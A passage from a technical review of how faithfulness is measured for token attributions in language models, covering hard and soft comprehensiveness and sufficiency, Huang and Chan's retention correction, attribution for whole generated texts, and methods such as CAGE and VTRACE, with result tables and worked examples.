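| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Rescaling changed the order of the models considerably and the order of the methods much less. Edin and colleagues say this holds on every dataset, though sufficiency on SNLI shows the opposite. They recommend rescaling for any comparison between models, including two training runs that differ only in their random seed, and for judging whether a single score is high. Raw scores are usually enough to rank several methods on one model. However, a correlation of 0.81 means some methods changed places, so a narrow lead on raw scores may not hold after rescaling.

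Large differences between models remained after rescaling. On the longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method, DecompX, reached a comprehensiveness of 0.75 on a BERT classifier and 0.44 on a RoBERTa classifier, although both were trained on the same film reviews. Edin and colleagues suspect that the RoBERTa model combines words in ways the attribution methods don't account for, but they did not test this.

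The number of model runs in the beam search grows with $B \times N^2$, whereas the raw score needs $N$ runs. With $B = 5$, the search on a BERT classifier of 110 million parameters took about a minute for 100 tokens and about ten minutes for 512 on an A100 GPU. One dataset, AG-News, needed $B = 1{,}000$ even though its texts are short. Edin and colleagues speculate that models trained on it respond only when several words are removed together. That would fit redundant cues, because removing "superb" alone changes almost nothing, and a narrow search may discard that candidate before it also removes "loved".

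This computation runs only once for the same model and inputs, however many attribution methods are tested, but it is still slow for text generation. Edin and colleagues say the time grows in proportion to model size. At that rate, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model would need over an hour for one target token after a 100-token prompt, and each further target token has its own limits to compute. Their experiments cover only classifiers, so how far the limits vary between language models that predict over a full vocabulary is also unknown.

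A search for the highest possible score also produces a ranking that attains it. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) uses such searches to look for rationales with the best comprehensiveness or sufficiency. Whether these rationales are better explanations depends on how far one trusts the measures. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports that simple methods can bring the scores close to their optimum without producing rationales that anyone would reasonably call more faithful, and concludes that the measures are unsuitable as benchmarks. Developers could also improve a model's scores by changing how it responds to fragments without changing its predictions on ordinary text. This is a serious objection to a public leaderboard, but it matters less when an evaluator compares existing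 attribution methods on a fixed model that nobody has tuned for the test.

Both measures also depend only on how an attribution ranks the tokens, not on how much weight it gives each one. If one attribution gives "not" 0.98 and "good" 0.01, and another gives them 0.50 and 0.49, the two have identical comprehensiveness and sufficiency at every rationale size, as long as the remaining tokens are ranked in the same order.

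## Can a test use the attribution scores themselves and not only their order?

A test can use the sizes of the scores by treating them as predictions of how much the output will change, or by using them to set how heavily it damages each token. The sizes matter because scores of 0.98 for "not" and 0.01 for "good" describe the model very differently from scores of 0.50 and 0.49, even though the order is the same.

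### Scores as predictions

Sarpong and Commey describe a measure by Yeh and colleagues, called infidelity, that treats the scores as predictions. The evaluator perturbs the input many times, adds up the scores of whatever each perturbation removed, and compares the total with the actual fall in the output:

$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

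Here $\phi$ is the list of scores, $f$ is the output to be explained and $I$ is a random perturbation. Lower infidelity is better. In the earlier "not good" review, removing "not" lowers the probability of "negative" by 0.85, removing "good" lowers it by 0.40, and removing both lowers it by 0.40. If these three removals count equally, the first attribution has an infidelity of 0.172 and the second 0.160. The lowest possible infidelity is 0.080, with scores of about 0.57 for "not" and 0.12 for "good". It can't be zero because the two words interact, and a sum of separate scores can't represent that interaction.

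Infidelity only makes sense for scores in the units of the output. Attention weights add up to 1 whatever the model predicts, so they would have high infidelity even if they were in the right proportions. Sarpong and Commey also note that, for a fixed distribution of perturbations, least squares gives the scores with the lowest infidelity. LIME fits its linear model in a similar way, which gives it an advantage on this test.

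### Scores as masking rates

Zhao and Aletras proposed measures that require only scores between 0 and 1. A language model represents each input token as an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. For each token, the evaluator draws a random mask $e_i$ of zeros and ones, with one entry for every number in the embedding $x_i$, and multiplies the two:

$$x'_i = x_i \odot e_i, \qquad e_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q_i)$$

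To test sufficiency, the evaluator sets $q_i$ to the token's score $a_i$, so a token with a score of 0.9 keeps about 90% of its numbers. To test comprehensiveness, the evaluator sets $q_i$ to $1 - a_i$, so the tokens with the highest scores lose the most. This soft perturbation is a form of dropout, a training technique that sets random parts of a network to zero.

Let $x'$ be the input that mostly keeps the high-scored tokens and $\bar{x}'$ the one that mostly loses them. Let $D$ be the fall in the target's probability when every embedding is zero. The formulas for the two measures, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, reduce to

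$$\text{Soft-NS} = 1 - \frac{\max\big(0,\, p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x')\big)}{D}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\, p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid \bar{x}')\big)}{D}$$

Both metrics apply the normalised sufficiency and comprehensiveness of Carton and colleagues to a softly perturbed input, and higher is better for both. The evaluator no longer has to choose a rationale size, because each token's score determines how much of it is perturbed. The two attributions for "not good" therefore produce different inputs. The first keeps nearly all of the embedding of "not" and hardly any of that of "good", while the second keeps about half of each.

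Zhao and Aletras compared the soft measures with the hard ones on four classification tasks, using five attribution methods. They calculated each measure's diagnosticity, which here is the share of cases in which it gives a real attribution a better score than random scores for the same input:

| Measure | Film reviews | Clinical trials | News topics | Reading comprehension | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
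| Hard comprehensiveness | 0.409 | 0.315 | 0.416 | 0.434 | 0.394 |
| Soft-NC | 0.431 | 0.628 | 0.649 | 0.406 | 0.529 |
| Hard sufficiency | 0.384 | 0.344 | 0.385 | 0.282 | 0.349 |
| Soft-NS | 0.467 | 0.560 | 0.294 | 0.527 | 0.462 |

The soft version did better in six of the eight comparisons. The exceptions are Soft-NC on reading comprehension and Soft-NS on news topics, though the paper's text has the two measures swapped. But three of the four averages are below one half, the score expected from chance. Ties may partly explain this if they count against a measure. Even so, Soft-NS failed to score the real attribution higher in more than half of cases, so the soft version improves on a very weak starting point.

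Zhao and Aletras also tried adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings and scaling the attention mask by the scores. Both did worse than random masking, perhaps because they are sensitive to tuning.

### The move to text generation

Zhao and Shan adapted the soft measures to language models in 2024 by putting the Hellinger distance in place of the fall in the target's probability. Let $H(x')$ be the distance between the distributions for the full and the perturbed prompt, and $H_0$ the distance when every embedding is zero:

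$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max\big(0,\, H_0 - H(x')\big)}{H_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H(\bar{x}')}{H_0}$$

They tested ReAGent and seven other methods on three GPT models and three OPT models, with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. These models are small and old by current standards. The long-range agreement task used the template stories by Vafa and colleagues. The two open-ended tasks used TellMeWhy, with 200 short narratives that each end in a question about a character's reasons, and WikiBio, with 238 biographies to continue. They scored only the target word in the agreement task, and in the open-ended tasks they scored every fifth generated token and averaged the scores.

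They reported each result as the logarithm of its ratio to the result for random scores, so zero means no better than random. This table gives averages over the six models:

| Task | Soft-NC, ReAGent | Soft-NC, best other method | Soft-NS, ReAGent | Soft-NS, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range agreement | 5.40 | 1.87 (integrated gradients) | 1.14 | 0.45 (integrated gradients) |
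| TellMeWhy | 4.50 | 2.16 (attention) | 1.02 | 0.05 (integrated gradients) |
| WikiBio | 1.98 | 1.91 (LIME) | 1.09 | 0.77 (integrated gradients) |

(For TellMeWhy, the paper's detailed results give ReAGent averages of about 3.49 and 0.85, which are lower but still the best.)

ReAGent's lead is less consistent than it looks from these averages. It has the top score in 23 of the 36 combinations of model, task and measure, but in only one of the six for GPT-J, the largest GPT model. Its results also vary with its settings. In seven runs of the long-range task on the smallest GPT-2 model, its Soft-NC score ranged from 1.48 to 4.01. The main comparison uses 4.01, but three of the seven runs scored lower than a rival method, Gradient SHAP, which scored 1.87.

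The size of the gap on long-range agreement is also suspicious. If the logarithms are natural, ReAGent's typical Soft-NC is about 34 times that of integrated gradients and 220 times that of random scores. Soft-NC rarely goes far above 1, so the random scores must have changed the output by less than one percent as much as blanking the whole prompt did, and most of the methods hardly disturbed the prompt.

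How concentrated the scores are may explain part of this. ReAGent ends with a softmax, so its scores add up to 1 and average about 0.03 on a 36-token prompt. If one token has nearly the whole total, soft perturbation removes nearly all of its embedding and the output changes, but if the total is evenly spread, every token loses about 3% of its embedding and the output barely changes. The result from a variant of ReAGent fits this explanation. The variant replaced words with random tokens instead of RoBERTa's predictions, ran for thousands of updates instead of a few hundred, and reached a higher Soft-NC on all six models. Each update adds to the scores before the softmax, so a long run tends to concentrate them.

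Other researchers adopted the measures. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) uses them alongside the hard versions and divides each by its random baseline. In *Noiser*, Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025) added Soft-NC and Soft-NS to get one faithfulness score for six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. Their method scores a token by the effect of adding noise to its embedding. On long-range agreement it averaged 5.07, compared with 3.01 for occlusion. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) still reports both soft measures among its main results, with deletion and insertion tests in an appendix.

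### Higher scores keep more words

Huang and Chan object that these comparisons don't give every method the same amount of text. They use a simpler soft perturbation, in which a single draw keeps or zeroes a token's whole embedding. For $m$ tokens with scores $s_i$, the retaining probability is the average score:

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i$$

The expected number of tokens kept is therefore the sum of the scores. Raising every score leaves more text in place for Soft-NS and removes more for Soft-NC, so it tends to improve both. An attribution that gave every token 0.99 would do very well on both measures without containing any information about the model. Adding the two measures, as Ghasemi Madani and colleagues do, doesn't cancel the bias.

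Huang and Chan ran the uncorrected measures on IMDb film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table compares their Soft-NS results with two tests, deletion and insertion, that depend only on the order of the scores. Both tests count flips instead of tracking a probability, so higher is better for deletion and lower is better for insertion. Value zeroing blanks a token's representation inside the network and measures the effect. Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method.

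| Method | Expected words kept | Soft-NS | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.177 | 0.172 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.215 | 0.134 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.169 | 0.128 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.257 | 0.085 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.262 | 0.083 |

Random scores rank above both attention and value zeroing on Soft-NS, even though these two methods order the words better than any other method in the table. Value zeroing may do well on word order partly because it resembles a deletion test, but attention has no such advantage. The Soft-NS comparison is unfair because it sets 80 words against 8.

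The objection also weakens the original evidence for the soft measures, because Zhao and Aletras compared real attributions with random ones without equalising their average scores. In one of their examples, a news report about the American softball team, integrated gradients gave all the words similar scores. The hard measures gave almost the same results for this attribution as for a random one. Soft-NC was 0.997 for integrated gradients and 0.003 for the random attribution, and Soft-NS was 0.962 and 0.315. Uniformly high attribution scores would produce the same pattern, although Zhao and Aletras considered it a strength of the soft measures.

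### Equal retention for every method

Huang and Chan correct the bias by raising all of an attribution's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average matches a target $\pi$:

$$\tilde{s}_i = s_i^{\alpha}, \qquad \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

A larger $\alpha$ lowers every score between 0 and 1 without changing their order. The average score falls steadily as $\alpha$ grows, so a program can find the right $\alpha$ by bisection, repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

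Take a four-token prompt and two attributions, A with scores (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and B with (0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7). A keeps 1.2 tokens on average and B keeps 3.0. A power of about 4.59 turns B's scores into roughly (0.62, 0.19, 0.19, 0.19), which also keep 1.2. The table gives the chance that the retained tokens are enough for the prediction in two imaginary models:

| What the model needs | A | B, uncorrected | B, corrected |
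|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first token | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| The first token and at least one other | 0.24 | 0.88 | 0.29 |

Without the correction, the test never ranks A above B. With it, the test ranks A higher when the model relies on one token and B higher when the model also relies on one of the others, as a faithfulness test should.

Huang and Chan repeat the test for 19 values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. They call the corrected measures π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC. For π-Soft-NC, a larger $\pi$ removes more of the high-scored text. They average the results over 15 random masks at each value, so the two measures together require 570 perturbed runs for a single target token, compared with ten for ERASER's five rationale sizes.

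The correction discards some of the information that the soft measures were supposed to use. If every score in A were squared, giving (0.81, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), the correction would reach the same target with half the power, and the masks would have the same probabilities at every $\pi$. Huang and Chan write that attributions that do well have "well-calibrated probabilities of importance", but the test can't show whether 0.1 or 0.01 is better calibrated. The test can still distinguish A from B, because no power turns one into the other.

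Scores of exactly zero cause a practical problem because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. An attribution that gives half of the tokens a score of zero can therefore never keep more than half of the text. The evaluator needs a stated rule for handling zeros, such as adding a small constant to every score. The evaluator must also first map negative scores, which mark tokens that make the target less likely, onto the range from 0 to 1, and the choice of mapping can change the result.

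### Results with equal retention

Huang and Chan tested nine sets of scores, including random ones, on Llama and Mistral. Besides IMDb, TellMeWhy and WikiBio, they used SST2, which contains single sentences from film reviews, and BoolQ, in which the model answers a yes-or-no question about a passage. These are the average areas over the five datasets. The third column of figures is a recalculation from their results for each dataset and does not appear in the paper:

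| Method | Llama, π-Soft-NS | Llama, π-Soft-NC | Llama, π-Soft-NC without BoolQ | Mistral, π-Soft-NS | Mistral, π-Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.502 | 0.365 | 0.499 |
| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.761 | 0.476 | 0.419 | 0.502 |
| Attention | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.567 | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| Value zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.568 | 0.463 | 0.516 |
| Saliency (plain gradients) | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.543 | 0.467 | 0.490 |
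| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.542 | 0.458 | 0.499 |
| Input × gradient | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.549 | 0.467 | 0.493 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.887 | 0.552 | 0.460 | 0.517 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.550 | 0.454 | 0.520 |

On sufficiency, all the methods except ReAGent are within 0.02 of one another on each model and clearly ahead of random scores. Huang and Chan acknowledge that no method dominates. Most methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ is above one half. This could be because the model needs more context than a small $\pi$ leaves it, or because the attributions misorder their top words, and Huang and Chan can't tell which. The first explanation is probably at least part of the answer, as it is for hard sufficiency.

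ReAGent ranked first in its own paper but did only about as well as random scores in Huang and Chan's tests. This is weak evidence that its earlier lead came from the biased measure, because the search also changed. ReAGent originally took between 108 and 364 updates on average, depending on the model, with a limit in the thousands. Huang and Chan allowed 32 because the method is slow. Even this shorter search took 17.5 seconds per film review on Llama, compared with 0.32 for Grad-ELLM. They also left ReAGent out of their test of the uncorrected measures, so we can't separate the effect of the correction from that of the shorter search.

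Grad-ELLM multiplies how closely each token matches an attention layer's query by how strongly the information the token supplies would raise the target's logit, then combines the results from several layers. Huang and Chan present its first place on π-Soft-NC as a main result, but on Llama that lead depends entirely on BoolQ. Recalculating without BoolQ puts value zeroing and attention ahead at 0.568 and 0.567, with Grad-ELLM fourth at 0.550. On Mistral, its lead over DeepLIFT is 0.003. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama, it scores 0.420 to attention's 0.416, but 0.392 to attention's 0.402 when BoolQ is excluded.

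Huang and Chan also tuned Grad-ELLM on these same measures. For each dataset and model, they chose the number of layers it combines from five options, based on its results. They ran most of the other methods on default settings. This difference in tuning could by itself produce leads as small as Grad-ELLM's on Mistral and the larger Llama.

### Normalised scores above 1

BoolQ influences the Llama average so much because its π-Soft-NC areas range from 1.56 to 2.40, while those on the other four datasets are all below 0.82. The gap between the best and worst methods is 0.84 on BoolQ and less than 0.04 on IMDb.

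Soft-NC can exceed 1 because it divides by the distance between the outputs for the full prompt and for an all-zero input, and a partly masked input can move the output further than that. Suppose a model gives "true" a probability of 0.8 for the full prompt and 0.6 for the all-zero input, with the rest going to "false". The Hellinger distance between these outputs is 0.156. If partly masking the passage lowers the probability of "true" to 0.1, the distance from the full-prompt output is 0.541 and Soft-NC is about 3.5. The score is high because the output for the all-zero input happens to be close to the output for the full prompt.

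π-Soft-NS has the opposite problem on such prompts. It returns zero whenever the retained text moves the output further than the all-zero input does, so a bad fragment gets the same score as a terrible one. Random scores reach a π-Soft-NC of 1.89 on BoolQ, more than attention or value zeroing, so large values there don't indicate a good attribution. An evaluator could cap each score at 1, as Carton and colleagues do, or leave out prompts with a very small $H_0$. Comparing methods within each dataset before averaging would also prevent the result from depending on a single dataset.

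### Fixed and dynamic attention

When a perturbation blanks "Japan", the transformer can compensate, because its attention weights depend on the input and later positions may draw more heavily on "flight" or "capital". Huang and Chan call the ordinary test, which allows this, dynamic routing. All the results above use it. They also ran a version with fixed routing, in which the program stores the attention weights from the full prompt and reuses them for every perturbed prompt. Later positions then give "Japan" the same weight as before but receive nothing from it.

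With fixed routing, the BoolQ areas on Llama drop to between 0.57 and 0.70, so the very large values came from the model redirecting its attention. Grad-ELLM also drops, to seventh of nine on π-Soft-NC, with 0.500 against 0.532 for value zeroing. On Mistral, Grad-ELLM stays first with 0.664, but values above 1 now appear on SST2, where ReAGent reaches 1.26 and random attribution reaches 1.03. The same kind of recalculation without SST2 puts attention first with 0.584 and Grad-ELLM sixth with 0.561.

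A user needs dynamic routing to find out what the model would have written without "Japan", because the model would redistribute its attention if that word were missing. Fixed routing is better for finding out which words supplied the information in the original run, especially when the prompt contains redundant cues that could substitute for one another. However, fixed routing requires access to the model's internals, and it combines attention weights from one input with embeddings from another, which never happens in normal use.

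## How is an attribution tested when the output is a whole text?

A hundred-token answer contains a hundred target tokens, but most users want to know why the model wrote the answer as a whole. Zhao and Shan scored every fifth token separately and averaged the results. Other researchers treat the whole text as one output and measure how perturbing the prompt affects it. In re-scoring, they compute the original text's probability under the perturbed prompt. In regeneration, they have the model write a new text from the perturbed prompt and compare it with the original.

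These tests can give opposite results. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Japan in a full sentence, and the model answers "The capital of Japan is Tokyo." Without the request for a full sentence, it answers "Tokyo". Re-scoring the original answer shows that it has become much less likely, but comparing the meanings of the two answers shows hardly any change.

Re-scoring is also much faster than regeneration, because a transformer can process every token of an existing text in a single pass but needs a separate pass for each token it generates. However, re-scoring requires the model's probabilities for a text that the evaluator supplies, while regeneration requires only the text the model outputs.

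### What the probability of a text measures

The log-probability of a text is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. If a perturbation turns the prompt $x$ into $\tilde{x}$, the original text $y$ therefore loses

$$\Delta(\tilde{x}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[ \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \ln p(y_t \mid \tilde{x}, y_{<t}) \big]$$

In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) use LIME and integrated gradients to explain this summed log-probability. The attribution scores of Shilpika and colleagues are differences of the same kind. If we average $\Delta$ over many texts that the model writes from the full prompt, we get the KL divergence from the distribution of texts under the full prompt to the one under the perturbed prompt. A single text gives only a noisy estimate of that average.

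Long texts have more tokens to lose probability, so they tend to dominate an average of sums over many prompts. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, who study models that answer questions about images, therefore divide by the length:

$$f(\tilde{x}) = \exp\Big( \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(y_t \mid \tilde{x}, y_{<t}) \Big)$$

This length-normalised likelihood is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, or about 0.55 for a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5.

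Both versions can hide which tokens changed. Suppose a 100-token answer contains five place names, and deleting "Japan" from the prompt makes each name ten times less likely but leaves the other 95 tokens unchanged. The summed log-probability falls by 11.5, so the whole text is 100,000 times less likely, but the length-normalised likelihood falls by only 11%. If deleting "Please write formally" instead makes every one of the 100 tokens 11% less likely, the sum and the mean fall by the same amounts. An evaluator who looks only at these two scores would conclude that "Japan" and the request for formality matter equally, even though "Japan" supplied all the facts and the request only adjusted the tone.

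The simplest remedy is to keep each token's fall and look at where the falls occur. An evaluator who cares about facts can also re-score only the names, numbers and dates. As with foils, the evaluator has to choose these tokens before seeing the attributions.

### When the text so far gives the answer away

Re-scoring keeps the generated prefix, which often contains the information that the perturbation removed from the prompt. Suppose a prompt reads "Ana buys 3 boxes of 4 pens. She gives away 2 pens. How many are left?" and the model answers "Ana starts with 12 pens. She has 10 left." Deleting the sentence about the boxes might lower the probability of "12" from 0.95 to 0.05, a fall of 2.94 in log-probability. The probability of "10" might fall only from 0.98 to 0.97, or 0.01 in log-probability, because "12 pens" is still in the prefix.

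A test of the whole answer would include the 2.94 and show that the sentence about the boxes matters, while a test of the final sentence alone would show almost no effect, although nobody could work out the answer without the boxes. Both results are correct, but the second measures what the prompt still contributes once the model has written "12 pens", and few users who ask where the 10 came from want to know that.

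Nguyen's Attribution Contract is a way of stating which question an attribution answers. It consists of five choices: the score that the attribution explains, what stays fixed, the output, the process that generates it, and the features that can receive credit. These are the choices for three common kinds of attribution:

| Choice | Next token, all context | Next token, prompt only | Whole text, prompt only |
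|---|---|---|---|
| Score | $\ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ | $\ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ | $\ln p(y \mid x)$ |
| Held fixed | nothing | generated prefix | generated text |
| Output | one token | one token | the whole text |
| Process | left to right | left to right | left to right |
| Features that can receive credit | prompt and prefix | prompt | prompt |

The process would differ for a diffusion language model, which starts from a masked or noisy sequence and refines all of it in steps. An attribution for such a model could assign credit to a refinement stage instead of a word.

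In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black." as "Le chien est noir." When the prefix can receive credit, integrated gradients gives most of the credit for "noir" to "Le chien est", because those words make an adjective likely to come next. When the same method is applied to the same model but only the prompt can receive credit, most of it goes to "black".

To measure how much attribution the prefix receives, Nguyen had OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, answer 120 questions from the dataset Natural Questions Open in at most 16 tokens each, then used integrated gradients to explain the logit of each answer token. On average, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution (ignoring signs), the question 25%, and the system prompt, which holds standing instructions, 10%. The remaining 36% went to the markers that structure the conversation. Much of that share went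 to the first marker, which tends to attract attention even though it carries no content.

A reader could easily take the 29% to mean that the question mattered less than it did. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy and describes a developer who finds an invented fact in a model's summary of a document. The attribution for the invented word assigns most of the credit to the words just before it in the summary and little to the document. The developer concludes that the document had nothing to do with the error and starts to adjust how the model selects its tokens. An attribution restricted to the document, with the preceding words of the summary held fixed, might have pointed to a misleading passage.

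Deleting the prefix's scores from the unrestricted attribution does not produce the restricted one. When Nguyen recomputed the scores with the prefix fixed, the new ranking of the prompt tokens had a correlation of 0.63 with the old one, and the two top-five lists shared 56% of their tokens on average. With integrated gradients, a fixed prefix keeps its real values along the whole path from the baseline, so the model processes different intermediate inputs and the gradients at the prompt tokens change.

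### Deletion tests on long answers

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, want an attribution to the prompt that also counts influence passing through the prefix. The usual way to explain part of a text is to run an attribution method on each of its tokens, discard the scores of earlier generated tokens, and add up what is left for the prompt. Their method, CAGE, keeps the discarded scores. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the scores for each generated token so that they add up to 1. This gives a matrix $A$ of direct influences, and CAGE adds up the influence along every path through it:

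$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

The series ends after finitely many terms because a token can only be influenced by earlier ones. In the pens example, suppose "She has 10 left" depends 70% on "Ana starts with 12 pens" and 30% on "She gives away 2 pens", and "Ana starts with 12 pens" depends 90% on the sentence about the boxes and 10% on "She gives away 2 pens". The usual method gives the sentence about the boxes a score of 0 and "She gives away 2 pens" a score of 0.3. CAGE gives them $0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.63$ and $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.37$, respectively.

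Walker and Ewetz tested this by re-scoring. They replaced prompt sentences with the marker that ends a text, starting with the sentence that had the highest score, and measured the probability of the original output after each replacement. A small area under the resulting curve means that the probability fell early. Each of the five attribution methods ran once in the usual way and once with CAGE, on 500 examples per dataset. In Math, the model solves word problems step by step. In MorehopQA, it combines facts from a long passage, and in Facts it repeats some of the claims in a list. These are the areas for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model:

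| Attribution method | Math, usual | Math, CAGE | MorehopQA, usual | MorehopQA, CAGE | Facts, usual | Facts, CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.429 | 0.412 | 0.474 | 0.412 | 0.299 | 0.290 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.429 | 0.409 | 0.470 | 0.418 | 0.303 | 0.293 |
| Sentence replacement, KL divergence | 0.238 | 0.222 | 0.332 | 0.320 | 0.217 | 0.214 |
| ReAGent | 0.277 | 0.218 | 0.358 | 0.319 | 0.234 | 0.220 |
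| Sentence replacement, log-probability | 0.285 | 0.221 | 0.341 | 0.307 | 0.245 | 0.227 |

CAGE had the smaller area in all 15 comparisons here, and Walker and Ewetz report the same result in every other comparison, though some of the margins are tiny. The choice of attribution method affects the area more than CAGE does. On Math, replacing sentences and measuring the KL divergence gives an area of 0.238, compared with 0.429 for integrated gradients. Part of that gap probably comes from the test, because both sentence-replacement methods insert the same end-of-text marker that the test inserts.

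CAGE's advantage may also depend on which text the test re-scores. In Math, the attribution explains only the final sentence, which gives the answer. If the test measures the probability of the whole response, it also scores the reasoning, which the usual attribution isn't meant to explain, while CAGE includes the prompt sentences behind that reasoning. If the test measures only the final sentence and keeps the reasoning in place, indirect influence can hardly show up, as in the example of the boxes of pens, and CAGE's advantage would be harder to explain. Walker and Ewetz refer to the probability of "the original output", which could mean either.

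The average gain of 40% in their abstract comes from a different experiment. They inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of the maths problems and counted how many of the real sentences received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the attribution. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. But this test is closer to a test of plausibility, because it assumes that the model uses every sentence about equally, as a person might expect.

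Yuan and colleagues avoid the ambiguity about the output by explaining and re-scoring the complete response. Their models look at an image, write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning and an answer, and keep that text for every test. The evaluator sorts the image regions and question words by score, divides them into 20 groups, and blurs the regions or blanks out the words one group at a time. If $f_k$ is the length-normalised likelihood after $k$ groups and $K$ is the number of groups, the curve for deletion is

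$$r_k = \min_{j \le k} \frac{f_j - f_K}{f_0 - f_K}$$

The curve starts at 1 for the full input and ends at 0 when every group has been removed. Each curve takes 21 runs of the model, regardless of the response's length.

This rescaling largely solves the problem of a few important words among many predictable ones, because a total fall in likelihood from 0.80 to 0.71 gives a curve of the same height as a fall from 0.80 to 0.10. It also magnifies noise when the prefix makes the text so predictable that deleting the entire input barely lowers the likelihood. If the likelihood falls only from 0.80 to 0.79, a change of 0.0025 moves the curve by a quarter of its height. An evaluator should therefore report $f_0 - f_K$ with the curve and leave out texts for which it is close to zero. Taking the minimum also keeps the curve flat when deleting a group makes the text more likely again, so this rise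 doesn't count against an attribution that ranks harmful words above useful ones.

Yuan and colleagues combine this with MAS, a measure that also uses the sizes of the scores. After each step, they compute the remaining groups' share $m_k$ of the total attribution and add the mismatch $|r_k - m_k|$ to the curve before computing the area. An attribution that assigns 90% of the total to the first group scores poorly if removing that group lowers the likelihood by only a tenth of its range.

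On six sets of questions about images, VTRACE's developers found that its deletion area was 18.0% smaller on average than that of the strongest rival method when both image and question were perturbed. Like CAGE, VTRACE adds up influence along all paths through the generated text. In a separate comparison, removing that step raised the area from 0.187 to 0.273, which suggests that indirect influence matters a great deal when the output includes long reasoning. VTRACE also balances its scores for images and words by measuring how far the response's log-probability falls without each of them. This is nearly what the deletion test measures, but omitting the balancing step raised the area only to 0.200.

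### Random removals

Deleting parts of the input in order of score barely tests whether the scores predict the effect of other changes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' ContextCite attributes a response to the sources in its context, such as the sentences of a document. Nguyen classifies its score as the joint probability of the whole response, and Walker and Ewetz classify it as a surrogate method. Its scores predict the effect of removing any set of sources, not just the top few. An evaluator can remove the $k$ highest-scored sources and measure the fall in the response's log-probability, or remove many random sets of sources and check whether the predicted falls match the actual ones.

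Suppose that three sources have scores of 4, 1 and 0. The predicted fall is 4 when the first and third are missing, 1 when the second and third are missing, and 5 when the first two are missing. Suppose also that re-scoring gives actual falls of 3.5, 0.2 and 3.6. The predictions are all too high, but they are in the right order, so their rank correlation with the actual falls is 1. Infidelity, which squares the errors, would penalise the overestimates.

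Removing random sets of sources is useful when sources are redundant, such as two documents that both state that the meeting is on Tuesday. A test that removes only the top source would fail every attribution, but some of the random sets will include both documents, and the large fall when both are removed raises the score of an attribution that credits both. However, a surrogate model trained on random removals has an advantage on this test, much as LIME does on infidelity.

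### Comparing a new text with the old one

Regeneration requires a function that turns a text into a number, which Paes and colleagues (2024) call a scalarizer. The crudest one checks for an exact match, but nearly every perturbation changes a long text somewhere, so most evaluators compare meanings instead. One way is to convert the old and new texts into vectors with a second model and compute the cosine of the angle between them, which is close to 1 for similar texts. Another is to use a model trained on pairs of sentences to judge whether the new text entails the old one, meaning that the old one must be true if the new one is.

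Each choice misses some changes. "The meeting is on Tuesday" and "The meeting is on Thursday" have similar vectors, so their cosine similarity may barely drop even though the only important word has changed. Entailment is better at catching contradictions, but it ignores changes of tone, order or language that may be what the user wants to explain.

Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, adapted sufficiency and comprehensiveness to regenerated text. Their attribution method, ESCI, trains a small network to recognise which prompts and responses belong together, then trains another to select the prompt sentences behind a given output sentence $y_T$. Let $x_S$ be the selected sentences and $F$ a measure of how much of $y_T$ survives in a text. Then

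$$\text{Suff} = F\big(\text{LLM}(x_S),\, y_T\big), \qquad \text{Comp} = F\big(\text{LLM}(x \setminus x_S),\, y_T\big), \qquad \text{Gap} = \text{Suff} - \text{Comp}$$

Comprehensiveness here is what remains after the selected sentences are removed, so lower is better. This is the reverse of the original definition. Sufficiency is also reversed, so a large positive gap is best.

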